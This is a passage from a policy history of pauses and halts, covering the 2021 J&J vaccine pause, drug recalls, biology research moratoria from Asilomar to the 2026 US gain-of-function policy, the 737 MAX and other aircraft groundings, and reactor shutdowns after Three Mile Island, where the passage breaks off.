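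Researchers disagree about whether the doubts spread to other vaccines. Mishra and Dexter found that about three-quarters of their participants had not changed their plans to take a rival vaccine. In Hamel and colleagues' poll, only 7 percent of unvaccinated adults said the news had made them less likely to want any COVID-19 vaccine. But Salmon, Schuh and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of vaccine pause due to Thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome*, found that 43 percent were less willing to take the rival vaccines. Part of the gap is probably because Salmon and colleagues described the safety problem to people just before asking how they felt about it. In their survey, 64 percent of people who distrusted the CDC were less willing to take a rival vaccine, compared with 22 percent of those who trusted it.

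Studies that followed attitudes over time mostly found little change. *Effect of the suspension of the J&J COVID-19 vaccine on vaccine hesitancy* (Hsieh, Rak and colleagues, 2022) used a large Census Bureau survey and found no significant change in the trend of hesitancy, although people who were already hesitant worried more about safety. Salmon and colleagues found that hesitancy among the unvaccinated rose by 0.7 percentage points a day before the pause and 0.4 points a day during it, then leveled off. Some of that rise was probably inevitable, because willing people left the unvaccinated group as they got vaccinated.

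In *Modeling Vaccination as a Diffusion Process*, an undergraduate thesis at Stanford, Kohler (2022) looked at doses instead of opinions and reached a far more pessimistic conclusion. Kohler estimated that the pause reduced first doses of all brands by 1.2 million a week, left 11 million fewer Americans vaccinated by mid-June, and caused as many as 500 additional COVID-19 deaths. The estimate depends on a model of how quickly vaccination would have slowed without the pause, and there is reason to think it would have slowed sharply. In Hamel and colleagues' polls, the share of adults who were eager for a vaccine but had not yet had one fell from 30 percent in March to 9 percent in April, mainly because many of them had been vaccinated.

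Evidence from Europe also suggests a small effect. Jain and Lorgelly (2022), in *The impact of pausing the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine on uptake in Europe*, compared countries that paused a similar vaccine in March 2021 with countries that did not, and found no significant difference in later vaccination. Kohler's figure is probably much too high, but surveys of intentions cannot rule out a smaller loss. Even a tenth of Kohler's upper estimate of extra deaths would exceed the one or so deaths that the pause directly prevented. The case for pausing therefore rests mostly on what officials learned in those ten days and on the trust they might have lost by carrying on.

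The same pause did more harm where people had no substitute. South Africa was giving its health workers the Johnson & Johnson vaccine and had no other. Its program lost two weeks just as a new wave of infections was starting, according to PLOS Blogs' *So What Was the Impact of Those Covid Vax Safety Pauses?*

### Batch numbers and medicine cabinets

Pausing a vaccine is simpler than recalling a medicine, because clinics hold the remaining doses and can stop giving them the same day. Vaccinators also record each patient's batch number. In a drug recall, the manufacturer knows which wholesalers received a batch, and the wholesalers know which pharmacies they supplied, but there is often no record of which patients received it.

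*Automating Individualized Notification of Drug Recalls to Patients* (2026) describes a project that tried to extend that trail by alerting patients through their online medical records. American companies averaged 330 drug recalls a year between 2012 and 2023. The software worked, but doctors had no easy way to see the manufacturer and batch number of the medicine a patient had received, so they might know that a patient took a recalled drug without knowing whether that patient's pills were affected.

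Recovery figures as complete as those from 1937 are scarce for modern drugs. Companies check whether their customers received the recall notice and followed it, which is easier than counting the pills recovered. Many recalls don't try to reach patients. *A four-year assessment of the characteristics of Rwandan FDA drug recalls* found that 95 percent of recalls stopped at the retail level. Experience with other household goods suggests that consumers return little. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission reported in 2017 that only about 6 percent of recalled items that consumers already had were returned, repaired or otherwise corrected. Manufacturers can sometimes fix medical device software remotely, but they have to physically retrieve recalled pills, which patients may already have taken.

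## Researchers halting their own work, from 1974

In July 1974, eleven American scientists asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different species. There was no product to recall, the scientists knew of nobody who had been hurt, and most of the experiments had not yet been done. Biologists have since paused or tried to prevent several other kinds of research. The organizers of the 2023 open letter asking AI developers to pause cited two of these, gain-of-function research and human germline modification, as examples of society stopping a dangerous technology.

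### The Berg letter

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. In the early 1970s, they usually copied it in the bacterium *E. coli*, some strains of which live in the human gut. Researchers at a 1973 conference worried that altered bacteria might escape and pass on dangerous genes, so they appealed to the National Academy of Sciences, which asked the biochemist Paul Berg to lead a study group. According to Invention & Technology's *The DNA Dilemma*, the group included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had helped invent the technique.

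In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974) asked scientists to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. Scientists could still insert other animal DNA into bacteria, but the group asked them to think carefully first. It also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, to study the hazards and write guidelines.

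The signatories admitted that the risk was "potential rather than demonstrated" and that some worthwhile experiments might never happen. The halt was to last until scientists had evaluated the hazards or found ways to contain them. This condition for ending it was loose, but the signatories also called for an international meeting early in 1975, which gave everyone a date to expect.

Many scientists protested the moratorium, but it was "universally observed," according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Nobody was inspecting laboratories, so this means only that no violation came to light.

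Compliance was relatively easy. Few laboratories could do the experiments, and their leaders mostly knew one another. Most depended on public grants, and the signatories had just asked the largest funder to write the rules, so a scientist who ignored them risked losing funding as well as reputation. The signatories were also among those best placed to do the experiments they were giving up, which made it harder to accuse them of holding back rivals. No company yet had a product to lose, and the wait was only seven months.

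### Matching experiments to containment at Asilomar

About 150 scientists, along with some lawyers and journalists, met at the Asilomar Conference Center in California on February 24–27, 1975. They agreed that most of the work should resume with precautions. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of containment and a short list of experiments that should still wait.

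| Risk level | Example of an experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Combining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Lab coats, no eating or drinking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Combining DNA from bacteria that do not normally exchange genes | Restricted access; safety cabinets for work that creates sprays |
| Moderate | Copying DNA from mammals or animal viruses in bacteria | Gloves, air pressure kept below that outside, weakened bacteria |
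| High | Making a virulent human pathogen resistant to more antibiotics | Airlocks, showers, treated air and waste, rigorously tested weakened bacteria |
| Deferred | Copying toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous pathogens | None considered adequate yet |

The most important new safeguard was the use of weakened bacteria. Scientists at the meeting realized they could breed strains that would struggle to survive outside a laboratory, which might make the work safer "by many orders of magnitude," and they agreed to share these strains freely. They also meant the precautions to be strictest at first and to change as evidence accumulated.

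In June 1976, NIH issued guidelines based on this approach. They are still a "term and condition of award" for institutions that NIH supports (NIH, 2026). Companies without NIH money did not have to follow them, but many did. NIH began relaxing the guidelines in the late 1970s, as the feared harms did not appear. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing them with a policy covering all biohazards.

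Critics objected to how the scientists had reached their decision. Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that scientists were making public policy by imposing and lifting the moratorium on their own. The organizers had also kept biological weapons and human genetic engineering off the agenda. This probably helped 150 people agree in four days, but it left no one responsible for the wider ethical questions.

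In July 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked Harvard and MIT to suspend the riskier experiments for three months, and later extended the suspension. A panel of residents, none of them molecular biologists, recommended letting the work go ahead under the NIH guidelines with some extra safeguards, and the council agreed in February 1977. The residents took longer than the scientists at Asilomar but reached a similar conclusion.

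### The bird flu pause of 2012

In 2011, the virologists Ron Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka separately reported making H5N1 bird flu viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, but it rarely passed from person to person. On January 20, 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in this kind of work.

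The researchers ended the pause on January 23, 2013, a year later. It had run past its deadline because governments were still deciding what rules they wanted. Even then, the researchers said that anyone in the United States or with US funding should wait for the American rules, which arrived in February, as Yandell reported in *Regulating Dangerous Research*. A fixed-length pause is hard to end on time if the reason for it remains.

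The pause covered experiments, but people were at least as worried about the papers describing them. Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024) recounts that the US government's advisers first recommended publishing the papers with some details removed. That proved impractical, so the advisers had to choose between full publication and none. In March 2012 they backed full publication, unanimously for Kawaoka's revised paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Both papers appeared within three months, which made the two teams' methods public while the experiments were paused.

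### The US funding pause, 2014 to 2017

The next halt came from the US government and concerned gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new abilities. The dispute is about experiments that could make a pathogen deadlier or more contagious. In October 2014, the government stopped new funding for studies expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more transmissible among them through the air. It asked scientists who already had grants to pause voluntarily.

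The Scientist's *dual-use research* links the decision to safety lapses at federal laboratories. That summer, dozens of CDC staff may have been exposed to live anthrax, and workers found forgotten vials of smallpox on the NIH campus. Neither accident involved gain-of-function research, but they undermined the assurance that good laboratories do not make such mistakes.

Agencies could exempt a project if it was urgently needed for public health or national security. Francis Collins, then NIH's director, later said that the pause had halted 21 projects and that NIH had exempted ten of them, five on influenza and five on MERS. Some of the MERS researchers had been adapting the virus to infect mice so that they could test treatments, which shows that the pause's definition of the research it covered was a poor match for the danger.

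NIH ended the pause in December 2017, when the health department introduced a new review. A panel of officials would examine proposals likely to create or use an enhanced pathogen capable of causing a pandemic, and advise on whether to fund them. A project would be reviewed only if somebody first recognized that it qualified. During the pause, NIH had decided that the pause didn't cover a US nonprofit's work with bat coronaviruses in Wuhan. Concern about US-funded studies in Wuhan later helped prompt a broader set of rules, according to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024).

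### The suspension of 2025

Those broader rules never took effect. On May 5, 2025, just before they were due to start, President Trump signed the executive order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), which suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until officials had written a new policy. CIDRAP's *New executive order targets certain pathogen research; states sue HHS over restructuring* noted that the abandoned framework had followed an extensive review.

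The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* reports that NIH stopped accepting new applications for such work within two days. In June, NIH ended support for projects by foreign entities in certain countries and began suspending the others. By late July, it had suspended more than 40 awards and flagged another 172, according to the advocacy group Treatment Action Group (2025).

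At least 22 of the suspended awards were for research on tuberculosis. Many of the researchers were using standard techniques to study how the bacterium resists drugs or evades the immune system. The American Society for Microbiology protested that researchers had used some of the halted methods safely for more than 40 years. Tuberculosis kills over a million people a year, so delaying new treatments also leads to deaths.

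Officials disagreed about which projects belonged on the list. NIH staff had judged nearly a dozen of the tuberculosis studies safe and left them out, but Matthew Memoli, NIH's principal deputy director, put them back. In a statement reprinted in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, NIH said the staff should have submitted every project that might qualify without deciding which ones did. Starting with a broad list makes some sense, but it works only if someone quickly removes the projects that don't qualify.

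That has not happened. The replacement policy, the US Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, appeared on July 20, 2026, more than 14 months after the order. It keeps the suspension in place until agencies have issued their own guidance and set up a review board. It gives them 120 days for the guidance in one passage and 180 in another. In mid-November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes, still listed the policy on its watchlist, and the projects NIH had flagged were still paused.

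For some research, the policy turns the halt into a ban on federal funding. The ban covers seven outcomes, such as making an agent more transmissible or reviving an extinct one, where the consequences for society could be serious. Work that might produce one of these outcomes needs a recommendation from the new board, which should normally decide within 90 days. Federally funded scientists who realize that their work may meet the definition must also stop immediately and report it within 24 hours. Breaking the rules could make an institution ineligible for federal life science funding for up to five years.

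Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, thinks the policy could be too permissive or too restrictive, depending on how officials apply it. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* summarizes his view and those of harsher critics.

### Edited babies and mirror bacteria

In November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose DNA he had edited when they were embryos, in an attempt to make them resistant to HIV. The girls could pass these changes on to their own children. Scientists at a 2015 summit had called such editing irresponsible but had not proposed a formal moratorium.

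In March 2019, eighteen scientists and ethicists, including Paul Berg, proposed a moratorium on heritable human gene editing in the journal *Nature*. Countries would pledge to allow none for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, a country could permit a particular use if it gave public notice, consulted other countries and found broad agreement at home. Laboratory research on embryos and edits that patients do not pass on could continue. David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter with Berg, opposed using the word "moratorium" because he feared the rules would become too rigid to change.

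Governments never adopted the proposal as a global agreement, but many already had laws with much the same effect. Françoise Baylis and colleagues found in a 2020 survey that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited heritable editing and none expressly permitted it. A Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison. In May 2025, three gene and cell therapy organizations called for a ten-year moratorium, which suggests they did not expect existing restraint to last without one.

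Scientists hope to halt work toward mirror-image bacteria before anyone can make them. Many biological molecules come in left- and right-handed forms. Life uses only one form of each of its main building blocks, and a mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that such a bacterium might escape both the immune systems of people, animals and plants and the viruses that normally kill bacteria. They argued that it could live on some nutrients that have no handedness, even though much of its food would have the wrong handedness.

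Scientists writing about mirror bacteria thought the organisms were at least a decade away and asked funders not to support attempts to create them. One author, Kate Adamala, had been working toward a mirror cell and gave up the project. The July 2026 US policy includes mirror organisms in its funding ban. No government had passed a law against the research by September 2026, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a report on a Chinese news site, and scientists disagreed about whether to ban it at this stage.

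### What stopped, what moved and what was only delayed

Most of the halted research eventually went ahead. In 1982, seven years after Asilomar, US regulators approved human insulin made by recombinant bacteria. Early in 2019, *Science* reported that the new US review had cleared both Kawaoka and Fouchier to resume the kind of bird flu experiments that had started the dispute. Delay was enough for recombinant DNA because scientists used the time to find safeguards. This is harder to argue for bird flu, since the main change was who reviewed the experiments.

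In 1978, a Harvard team trying to produce human insulin moved its experiment to Porton Down, a British military research site, because US rules required the highest containment. Genentech and its academic partners produced it first. They built the gene chemically instead of copying it from human cells, and so avoided most of the restrictions. As a private company, Genentech also did not depend on NIH grants.

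Privately funded research remains the largest gap. The 2026 policy states that stopping all US gain-of-function research would require a new law, and it only encourages institutions without federal funding to follow similar procedures. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that officials will explore extending controls to privately funded work. The policy also exempts most purely computational research, even when scientists use it to design new biological agents, but it would apply once they proposed making one with federal money.

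Embryo editing faces similar pressure. In 2025, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Preventive, a California start-up with about $30 million in funding, had considered working in the United Arab Emirates. The company says it will not attempt a pregnancy unless research shows that editing is safe.

Heritable editing is nevertheless the best evidence that a halt on research can last. No one has publicly confirmed the birth of an edited baby since the three from He's experiments. Creating one requires a fertility clinic, willing parents and a pregnancy, and in many countries it is a crime. Mirror bacteria offer no such evidence yet, because nobody knows how to make them. But stopping early disrupts little, since few scientists have built careers on the work and no company depends on it.

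## Grounding aircraft fleets, from the DC-10 to the 737 MAX and after

A grounded airliner is harder to hide than halted research, because its owner must register it with a government, mechanics keep records by serial number, and air traffic controllers track its flights. Aviation regulators can therefore stop a whole fleet within hours of deciding to. They have sometimes decided too late, most seriously when they let the Boeing 737 MAX keep flying after a crash in 2018 and a second one crashed in 2019.

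### Who can ground an airplane

Regulators issue a type certificate for an aircraft design and an airworthiness certificate for each airplane built to it. If a regulator later discovers an unsafe condition, it usually issues an **airworthiness directive**, a binding instruction to owners to inspect, repair or change something by a deadline. Most directives let the aircraft keep flying in the meantime. An emergency directive takes effect as soon as owners receive it, and it grounds the aircraft if it requires the work before the next flight.

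The FAA can also suspend a type certificate, or issue an immediate order under 49 U.S.C. 46105(c) when its administrator finds an air safety emergency. It chose the immediate order for the 737 MAX. The FAA's *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019) barred US airlines from flying the MAX anywhere and everyone else from flying it in the United States. Aircraft already in the air could land as planned but not take off again. Airlines could get permits to move empty planes to storage or repair, and Boeing could get permission for test flights. A pilot who disobeyed faced a fine of up to $1,466 per flight, but an airline could lose its right to operate. The order had no end date and would last until the administrator decided that the emergency no longer required it.

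The FAA has power only over US airspace and US operators. Under the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, the country where an airplane is registered certifies that it is airworthy. Other countries must generally accept that certificate if it meets international minimum standards, but each country controls its own airspace. In practice, most regulators follow the one in the manufacturer's home country, which knows the design best. Airlines can also act alone. Loyola University Chicago's *Grounding* describes how Ethiopian Airlines and several other airlines stopped flying their 737 MAX jets after the 2019 crash.

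### The DC-10 and the 787

On May 25, 1979, the left engine and the pylon attaching it to the wing tore off an American Airlines DC-10 during takeoff from Chicago. The crash killed 273 people. The FAA first ordered inspections, which found damage on other DC-10s, and on June 6 it suspended the plane's type certificate. It also barred foreign DC-10s from US airspace. Investigators blamed a maintenance shortcut used by some airlines, which removed the engine and pylon in one piece with a forklift and could crack the pylon. The FAA restored the certificate on July 13, after 37 days, with new rules for inspection and maintenance. European regulators had already let their own airlines resume DC-10 flights outside the US in June.

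No one had died when the FAA grounded the Boeing 787 in January 2013. On January 7, a battery caught fire on a Japan Airlines 787 parked in Boston. Nine days later, another overheated battery forced an All Nippon Airways 787 to make an emergency landing in Japan. Both airlines stopped flying the model, and the FAA grounded it the same day with an emergency directive. Only about 50 were in service worldwide.

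The FAA approved the 787's return in April 2013, when investigators still did not know why the batteries had failed. Boeing had redesigned the battery to make a fire less likely and put it in a steel box that vented smoke outside the airplane. The FAA accepted that a battery failure would no longer endanger the flight, so it did not wait for a full explanation. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, finished its investigation in November 2014 and criticized Boeing's testing and the FAA's oversight. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) later found similar faults in the approval of the 737 MAX.

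### A single sensor and a risk estimate

The 737 MAX's engines are larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted farther forward, and they tended to push the plane's nose up in some unusual maneuvers. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose back down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor failed, MCAS could force the nose down repeatedly during normal flight. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, with the FAA's approval.

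This happened on Lion Air flight 610, which crashed into the sea off Indonesia on October 29, 2018, killing all 189 people on board. MCAS had activated more than 20 times. On November 7, the FAA issued an emergency directive telling pilots to respond to such an event with the existing emergency procedure for a runaway stabilizer, in which they cut power to the stabilizer's motor. Officials had deleted any mention of MCAS from the draft because they thought an unfamiliar name might confuse pilots in an emergency. Boeing described the system to airlines three days after the directive.

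In early December, FAA staff estimated that without a change to MCAS, there could be more than 15 fatal crashes over the 30-year life of a fleet of 4,800 aircraft, killing over 2,900 people. The FAA let the MAX keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software, which it expected to be ready by July 2019.

A rough calculation shows why that could have seemed acceptable. Fifteen crashes among 4,800 aircraft over 30 years is one crash per 9,600 aircraft-years of service. The roughly 350 MAX jets then flying would have accumulated only about 200 aircraft-years by July. If the risk was steady, the chance of another crash before the fix arrived was about 2 percent.

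But the estimate assumed that 99 out of 100 pilots would respond correctly. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond, compared with the four seconds in FAA guidance, and had judged the result "catastrophic." The House committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA. But the FAA did have a warning from Indonesia, where the Lion Air airplane had suffered the same fault the day before it crashed. That crew had recovered with help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, which meant that one of the two crews known to have faced the problem had failed. Two flights are far too few to establish a rate, but if half of all crews failed, the same calculation would predict about one crash by July.

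### Three days in March 2019

Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after takeoff on March 10, 2019, killing all 157 people on board. The crew had begun the procedure in the FAA's directive and cut power to the stabilizer motor. But the airplane was flying too fast for them to move the stabilizer by hand, and after they restored power, MCAS pushed the nose down again. US investigators later said the crew was also at fault for letting the airplane fly so fast, but the FAA's temporary measure had relied on pilots not making such mistakes.

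China's regulator grounded the MAX on March 11, citing the similarity between the two crashes. The FAA told other authorities that day that it had no data to justify action. On March 12, the European Union's regulator and many others grounded the airplane. That evening, Daniel Elwell, the FAA's acting administrator, said that a review had found "no systemic performance issues" and that no other authority had supplied data to justify a grounding. Some 40 other countries had barred the MAX by the time Canada did so on March 13, according to WHYY's *U.S., Canada ground Boeing 737 Max 8s after Ethiopia crash*.

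Two pieces of evidence changed the FAA's mind on March 13. Refined satellite tracking data showed the two airplanes had followed similar flight paths. Investigators had also found a part in the Ethiopian wreckage showing that the wing flaps were retracted, the only position in which MCAS worked. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of safety, told the House committee that Boeing presented this evidence to him in an urgent call. He then went to Elwell's office and said the fleet had to be grounded. AVweb's *U.S. Grounds 737 MAX* reported that Boeing also recommended suspending the MAX worldwide. The FAA issued its order at 3 p.m.

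Some FAA engineers in Seattle had wanted to act sooner. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that one engineer had estimated the risk of another crash at more than 13 times the level in FAA guidelines (MarketBeat, 2023). An official said this analysis, which the FAA never completed, suggested a 25 percent chance of an accident within 60 days.

MarketBeat presented the inspector general's report as evidence that managers had overruled their engineers, while AVweb's *DOT's Third FAA Review Suggests 'Lessons Learned' From 737 Max* said the FAA had simply waited for better data. Both accounts fit the events, since waiting for data meant rejecting the engineers' advice. According to CNN (2023), the inspector general concluded that the wait followed the FAA's usual process but called that process "outdated." HSToday added that the FAA had not updated the underlying guidance in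 over a decade and lacked figures on how pilots react to problems. The 2018 risk estimate had depended on such figures.

The three-day wait was probably a smaller mistake than leaving the MAX in service after the Lion Air crash. If the engineer's estimate was right and the risk was constant, there was about a 1.4 percent chance of another crash in those three days.

### The 20-month route back

In November 2018, a Boeing official told American Airlines pilots that the MCAS fix might take "six weeks-ish." The FAA approved the final version two years later. Part of the delay came from other faults that engineers found on closer inspection. In January 2020, the flight computers on a test airplane failed to start properly with the new software. Electrical wires also ran too close together in about a dozen places, which in rare cases could have caused pilots to lose control of the stabilizer.

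Foreign regulators were also less willing to rely on the FAA. Authorities from nine other jurisdictions, including China and the European Union, joined a panel that reviewed how the FAA had approved the MAX. Canadian, European and Brazilian regulators helped evaluate the new pilot training. The FAA used simulators to test how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure, since the assumption about their reactions had proved wrong in 2018. Investigators for the Senate Commerce Committee nevertheless found that Boeing had "inappropriately influenced" these tests.

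The revised MCAS compares two sensors and does not act if they disagree. It also pushes the nose down only once per event, with too little force to overpower the pilot. Pilots must train for it in a simulator, an expense that Boeing had designed and marketed the MAX to avoid.

The FAA lifted the 737 MAX grounding order on November 18, 2020. Its *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order* treated three groups of aircraft differently. Newly built planes could fly once the FAA had certified them. Foreign planes could enter US airspace if their own regulators required the new design or something equally safe. Existing US planes came under a new directive, 2020-24-02, which required owners to correct each plane before flying it again. Airlines also had to complete training and maintenance.

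Other regulators lifted their groundings on their own schedules. Canada and the European Union cleared the MAX to fly again in January 2021, with some extra requirements. China accepted the design changes in December 2021, but its airlines did not resume passenger flights until January 2023, almost four years after the grounding. The pandemic had reduced demand for aircraft, and many observers suspected that trade disputes with the United States also contributed to the delay.

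The FAA kept some restrictions on Boeing long after lifting the grounding. During the halt, it stopped letting Boeing issue the final airworthiness certificate for each new MAX. Grantham-Philips (2026), in *FAA orders crack inspections for hundreds of Boeing 737 Max jets*, reported that the FAA allowed Boeing to certify all of its MAX and 787 planes again only in July 2026.

### Narrower groundings since 2024

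On January 5, 2024, an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 lost a door plug in flight, a panel that filled an opening for an exit the airline did not need. The next day the FAA grounded 171 MAX 9s with door plugs, but not the MAX 8 or MAX 9s with a working door in the same place. The NTSB found that the four bolts meant to hold the plug were missing when Boeing delivered the airplane, according to CNN's *FAA orders inspection of hundreds of 737 Max jets for cracks* (2026). Mechanics could check for this fault one airplane at a time, so the grounding lasted only about three weeks. The inspector general later called the FAA's oversight of Boeing's production lines "not effective," as FLYING reported.

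In late 2025, regulators halted part of the much larger Airbus A320 family. On October 30, a JetBlue A320 suddenly dropped in flight, injuring several passengers. Airbus concluded that intense solar radiation might have corrupted data in a flight-control computer. On November 28, the European regulator ordered airlines to fix the affected computers before carrying passengers again. About 6,000 aircraft needed the work, but on most, mechanics only had to restore an earlier version of the software, which took a few hours. By December 1, fewer than 100 still needed the fix. Boeing had no earlier version of the MAX's software it could have restored in the same way.

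On November 4, 2025, a UPS cargo MD-11 lost its left engine and pylon while taking off from Louisville, Kentucky. Three crew members and twelve people on the ground died. Investigators traced the accident to a fractured bearing in the engine mount, according to *FedEx bestellt Boeing 777F und 777-8F* (2026) on the German aviation site aero.de. UPS and FedEx parked their MD-11s on Boeing's advice before the FAA issued an emergency directive on November 8 grounding every MD-11. The FAA soon grounded the older DC-10 too, because it has a similar engine mount.

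Boeing had warned airlines in 2011 about earlier failures of the same part but judged that they would not endanger a flight. UPS retired its MD-11s. FedEx returned some of its MD-11s to service in 2026, after the grounding hurt its financial results, as aero.de reported in *MD-11-Grounding belastet Fedex* (2026). FedEx plans to retire the model by 2032, according to Reuters' *FedEx orders 16 Boeing cargo jets ahead of MD-11 retirement* (2026).

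| Grounding | Aircraft affected | Condition for flying again | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| DC-10, 1979 | All | New inspection and maintenance rules | 37 days in the US |
| 787, 2013 | All, about 50 | Redesigned and enclosed battery | About 3 months |
| 737 MAX, 2019 | All, 387 worldwide | New software, rewiring and pilot training | 20 months in the US |
| 737 MAX 9, 2024 | 171 with a door plug | Inspection of each airplane | About 3 weeks |
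| A320 family, 2025 | About 6,000 with the affected computers | Earlier software, or new hardware | A few days for most |
| MD-11, 2025 | All | Inspection and repair of the engine mounts | About 6 months at FedEx |

Regulators still ground entire models when they cannot tell which aircraft are safe. Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Grounds Elixir Aircraft Following Fatal Accident* that the FAA had prohibited flights of the Elixir, a small French training airplane, while investigators were looking for the cause of a crash.

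Inspections are often enough. In August 2026, the FAA ordered checks for cracks around a service door on 471 MAX jets but did not ground them. It reasoned that repeated inspections would give airlines several chances to find a crack before it became dangerous. That reasoning works for damage that grows slowly and that mechanics can see, but it would not have worked for MCAS, which could bring down an airplane within minutes of a sensor failing.

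The FAA has also continued to rely on pilots while it waits for repairs. On some MAX engines, a safety device can release smoke into the cockpit after engine damage. AviationPros' *Government Watchdog Urges FAA to Address Boeing Max Engine Issue* reported the inspector general's warning that pilots remained "vulnerable" because the FAA had not given them adequate guidance and because simulators did not properly reproduce the problem.

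### Why the industry accepts groundings

Groundings work partly because few companies build large airliners. A regulator can quickly reach the engineers who understand a design, and the manufacturer can contact every airline that flies it. Detailed records also let regulators separate suspect airplanes from the rest, as the FAA did with the door plugs.

When a model is grounded, airlines can usually use other aircraft. In March 2019, US airlines had 74 MAX jets among several thousand airliners, so most passengers could still travel. The grounding still cost Boeing roughly $20 billion directly, including compensation to airlines.

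Manufacturers and airlines also need passengers to believe that flying is safe. That helps explain why Boeing eventually recommended suspending the MAX, and why airlines sometimes park aircraft before a regulator orders them to. But this incentive is much weaker while the public is unaware of the danger. Boeing, for example, delivered nearly 150 more MAX jets between the two crashes.

### The missed halt between the crashes

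House committee staff blamed the MAX disaster partly on "regulatory capture," meaning that the FAA had come to serve Boeing, the company it was supposed to supervise. Bahrami's career illustrates how close the two were. He had worked for a manufacturer that later merged with Boeing, then for the FAA, then for a trade group representing Boeing and other companies, before returning to the FAA as head of safety in 2017. He and other officials told the committee's leaders that the Lion Air crash was a "one-off."

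The case for regulatory capture at the FAA is plausible but incomplete. Democratic staff wrote the report, and Bahrami, who had no part in certifying the MAX, told them that cockpit design had always relied on pilots to handle certain failures. FAA officials may have believed this, and Boeing had not told the FAA about the test pilot who reacted too slowly.

The FAA also judged Boeing by a standard that was too easy to meet, since an airplane could apparently comply with every rule and still be unsafe to fly. In February 2019, the FAA office that supervised Boeing drafted a review of its approval of MCAS. The draft identified some questionable assumptions but found no violation of the rules and recommended no mandatory corrections.

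No foreign regulator grounded the MAX after the Lion Air crash, so the FAA's closeness to Boeing cannot fully explain why the plane kept flying. But those regulators depended heavily on the FAA for information about the design, and the FAA's risk estimate was internal. After the second crash, they could see the pattern for themselves and close their own airspace without waiting for the FAA.

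## Shutting down reactors after Three Mile Island and Fukushima

Unlike a grounded airplane, a nuclear reactor stays dangerous after it stops. The accidents at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 and Fukushima in Japan in 2011 both happened at reactors that had already shut down automatically. Afterward, authorities kept many undamaged reactors closed. Some reopened within weeks and others never did. Economists have tried to estimate how many people died because of the closures.

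### Why a stopped reactor still needs cooling

A reactor produces heat by splitting uranium atoms in a chain reaction. Control rods can stop the reaction within seconds, which engineers call "tripping" the reactor. But the fragments of the split atoms are radioactive and keep giving off **decay heat**. Decay heat is about 6 or 7 percent of full power just after a trip, roughly 1 percent an hour later and about half a percent after a day. In a reactor that makes 3,000 megawatts of heat at full power, half a percent is 15 megawatts, enough to boil away more than 20 tons of water an hour. If the pumps stop supplying water, the fuel can melt.

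Halting nuclear power can mean three things. A trip shuts down one reactor, usually automatically. A regulator can order the owners of similar reactors to shut them down, which is routine as long as the cooling systems are intact. A regulator can also stop issuing licenses for new reactors, which leaves existing ones running.

### The orders of May 1979

Early on March 28, 1979, a failure stopped the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators at Three Mile Island's Unit 2, and the reactor automatically shut down. According to the *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a relief valve then stuck open and let cooling water escape, while the control room instruments indicated that it had closed. Operators thought the system was too full and cut back the emergency water. About half the core melted, but very little radiation escaped,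 and the NRC found no detectable health effects.

The NRC had missed a warning before the accident. *Three Mile Island* (Walker, 2004), a history by the agency's own historian, describes a similar loss of cooling water at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio in 1977, which an operator stopped in time. Neither the NRC nor the manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, effectively warned the owners of other reactors. Boeing and the FAA made a similar mistake with the 737 MAX four decades later.

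After the Three Mile Island accident, the NRC took 40 days to start ordering similar reactors to shut down. On April 1, it sent their operators a bulletin asking them to take certain precautions. Later that month, the Harvard Crimson quoted a spokesman as saying that the agency was not considering closing any plants. Between May 7 and May 17, the NRC ordered every reactor of similar design to shut down or stay shut. The orders affected seven operating reactors (NRC, 1979).

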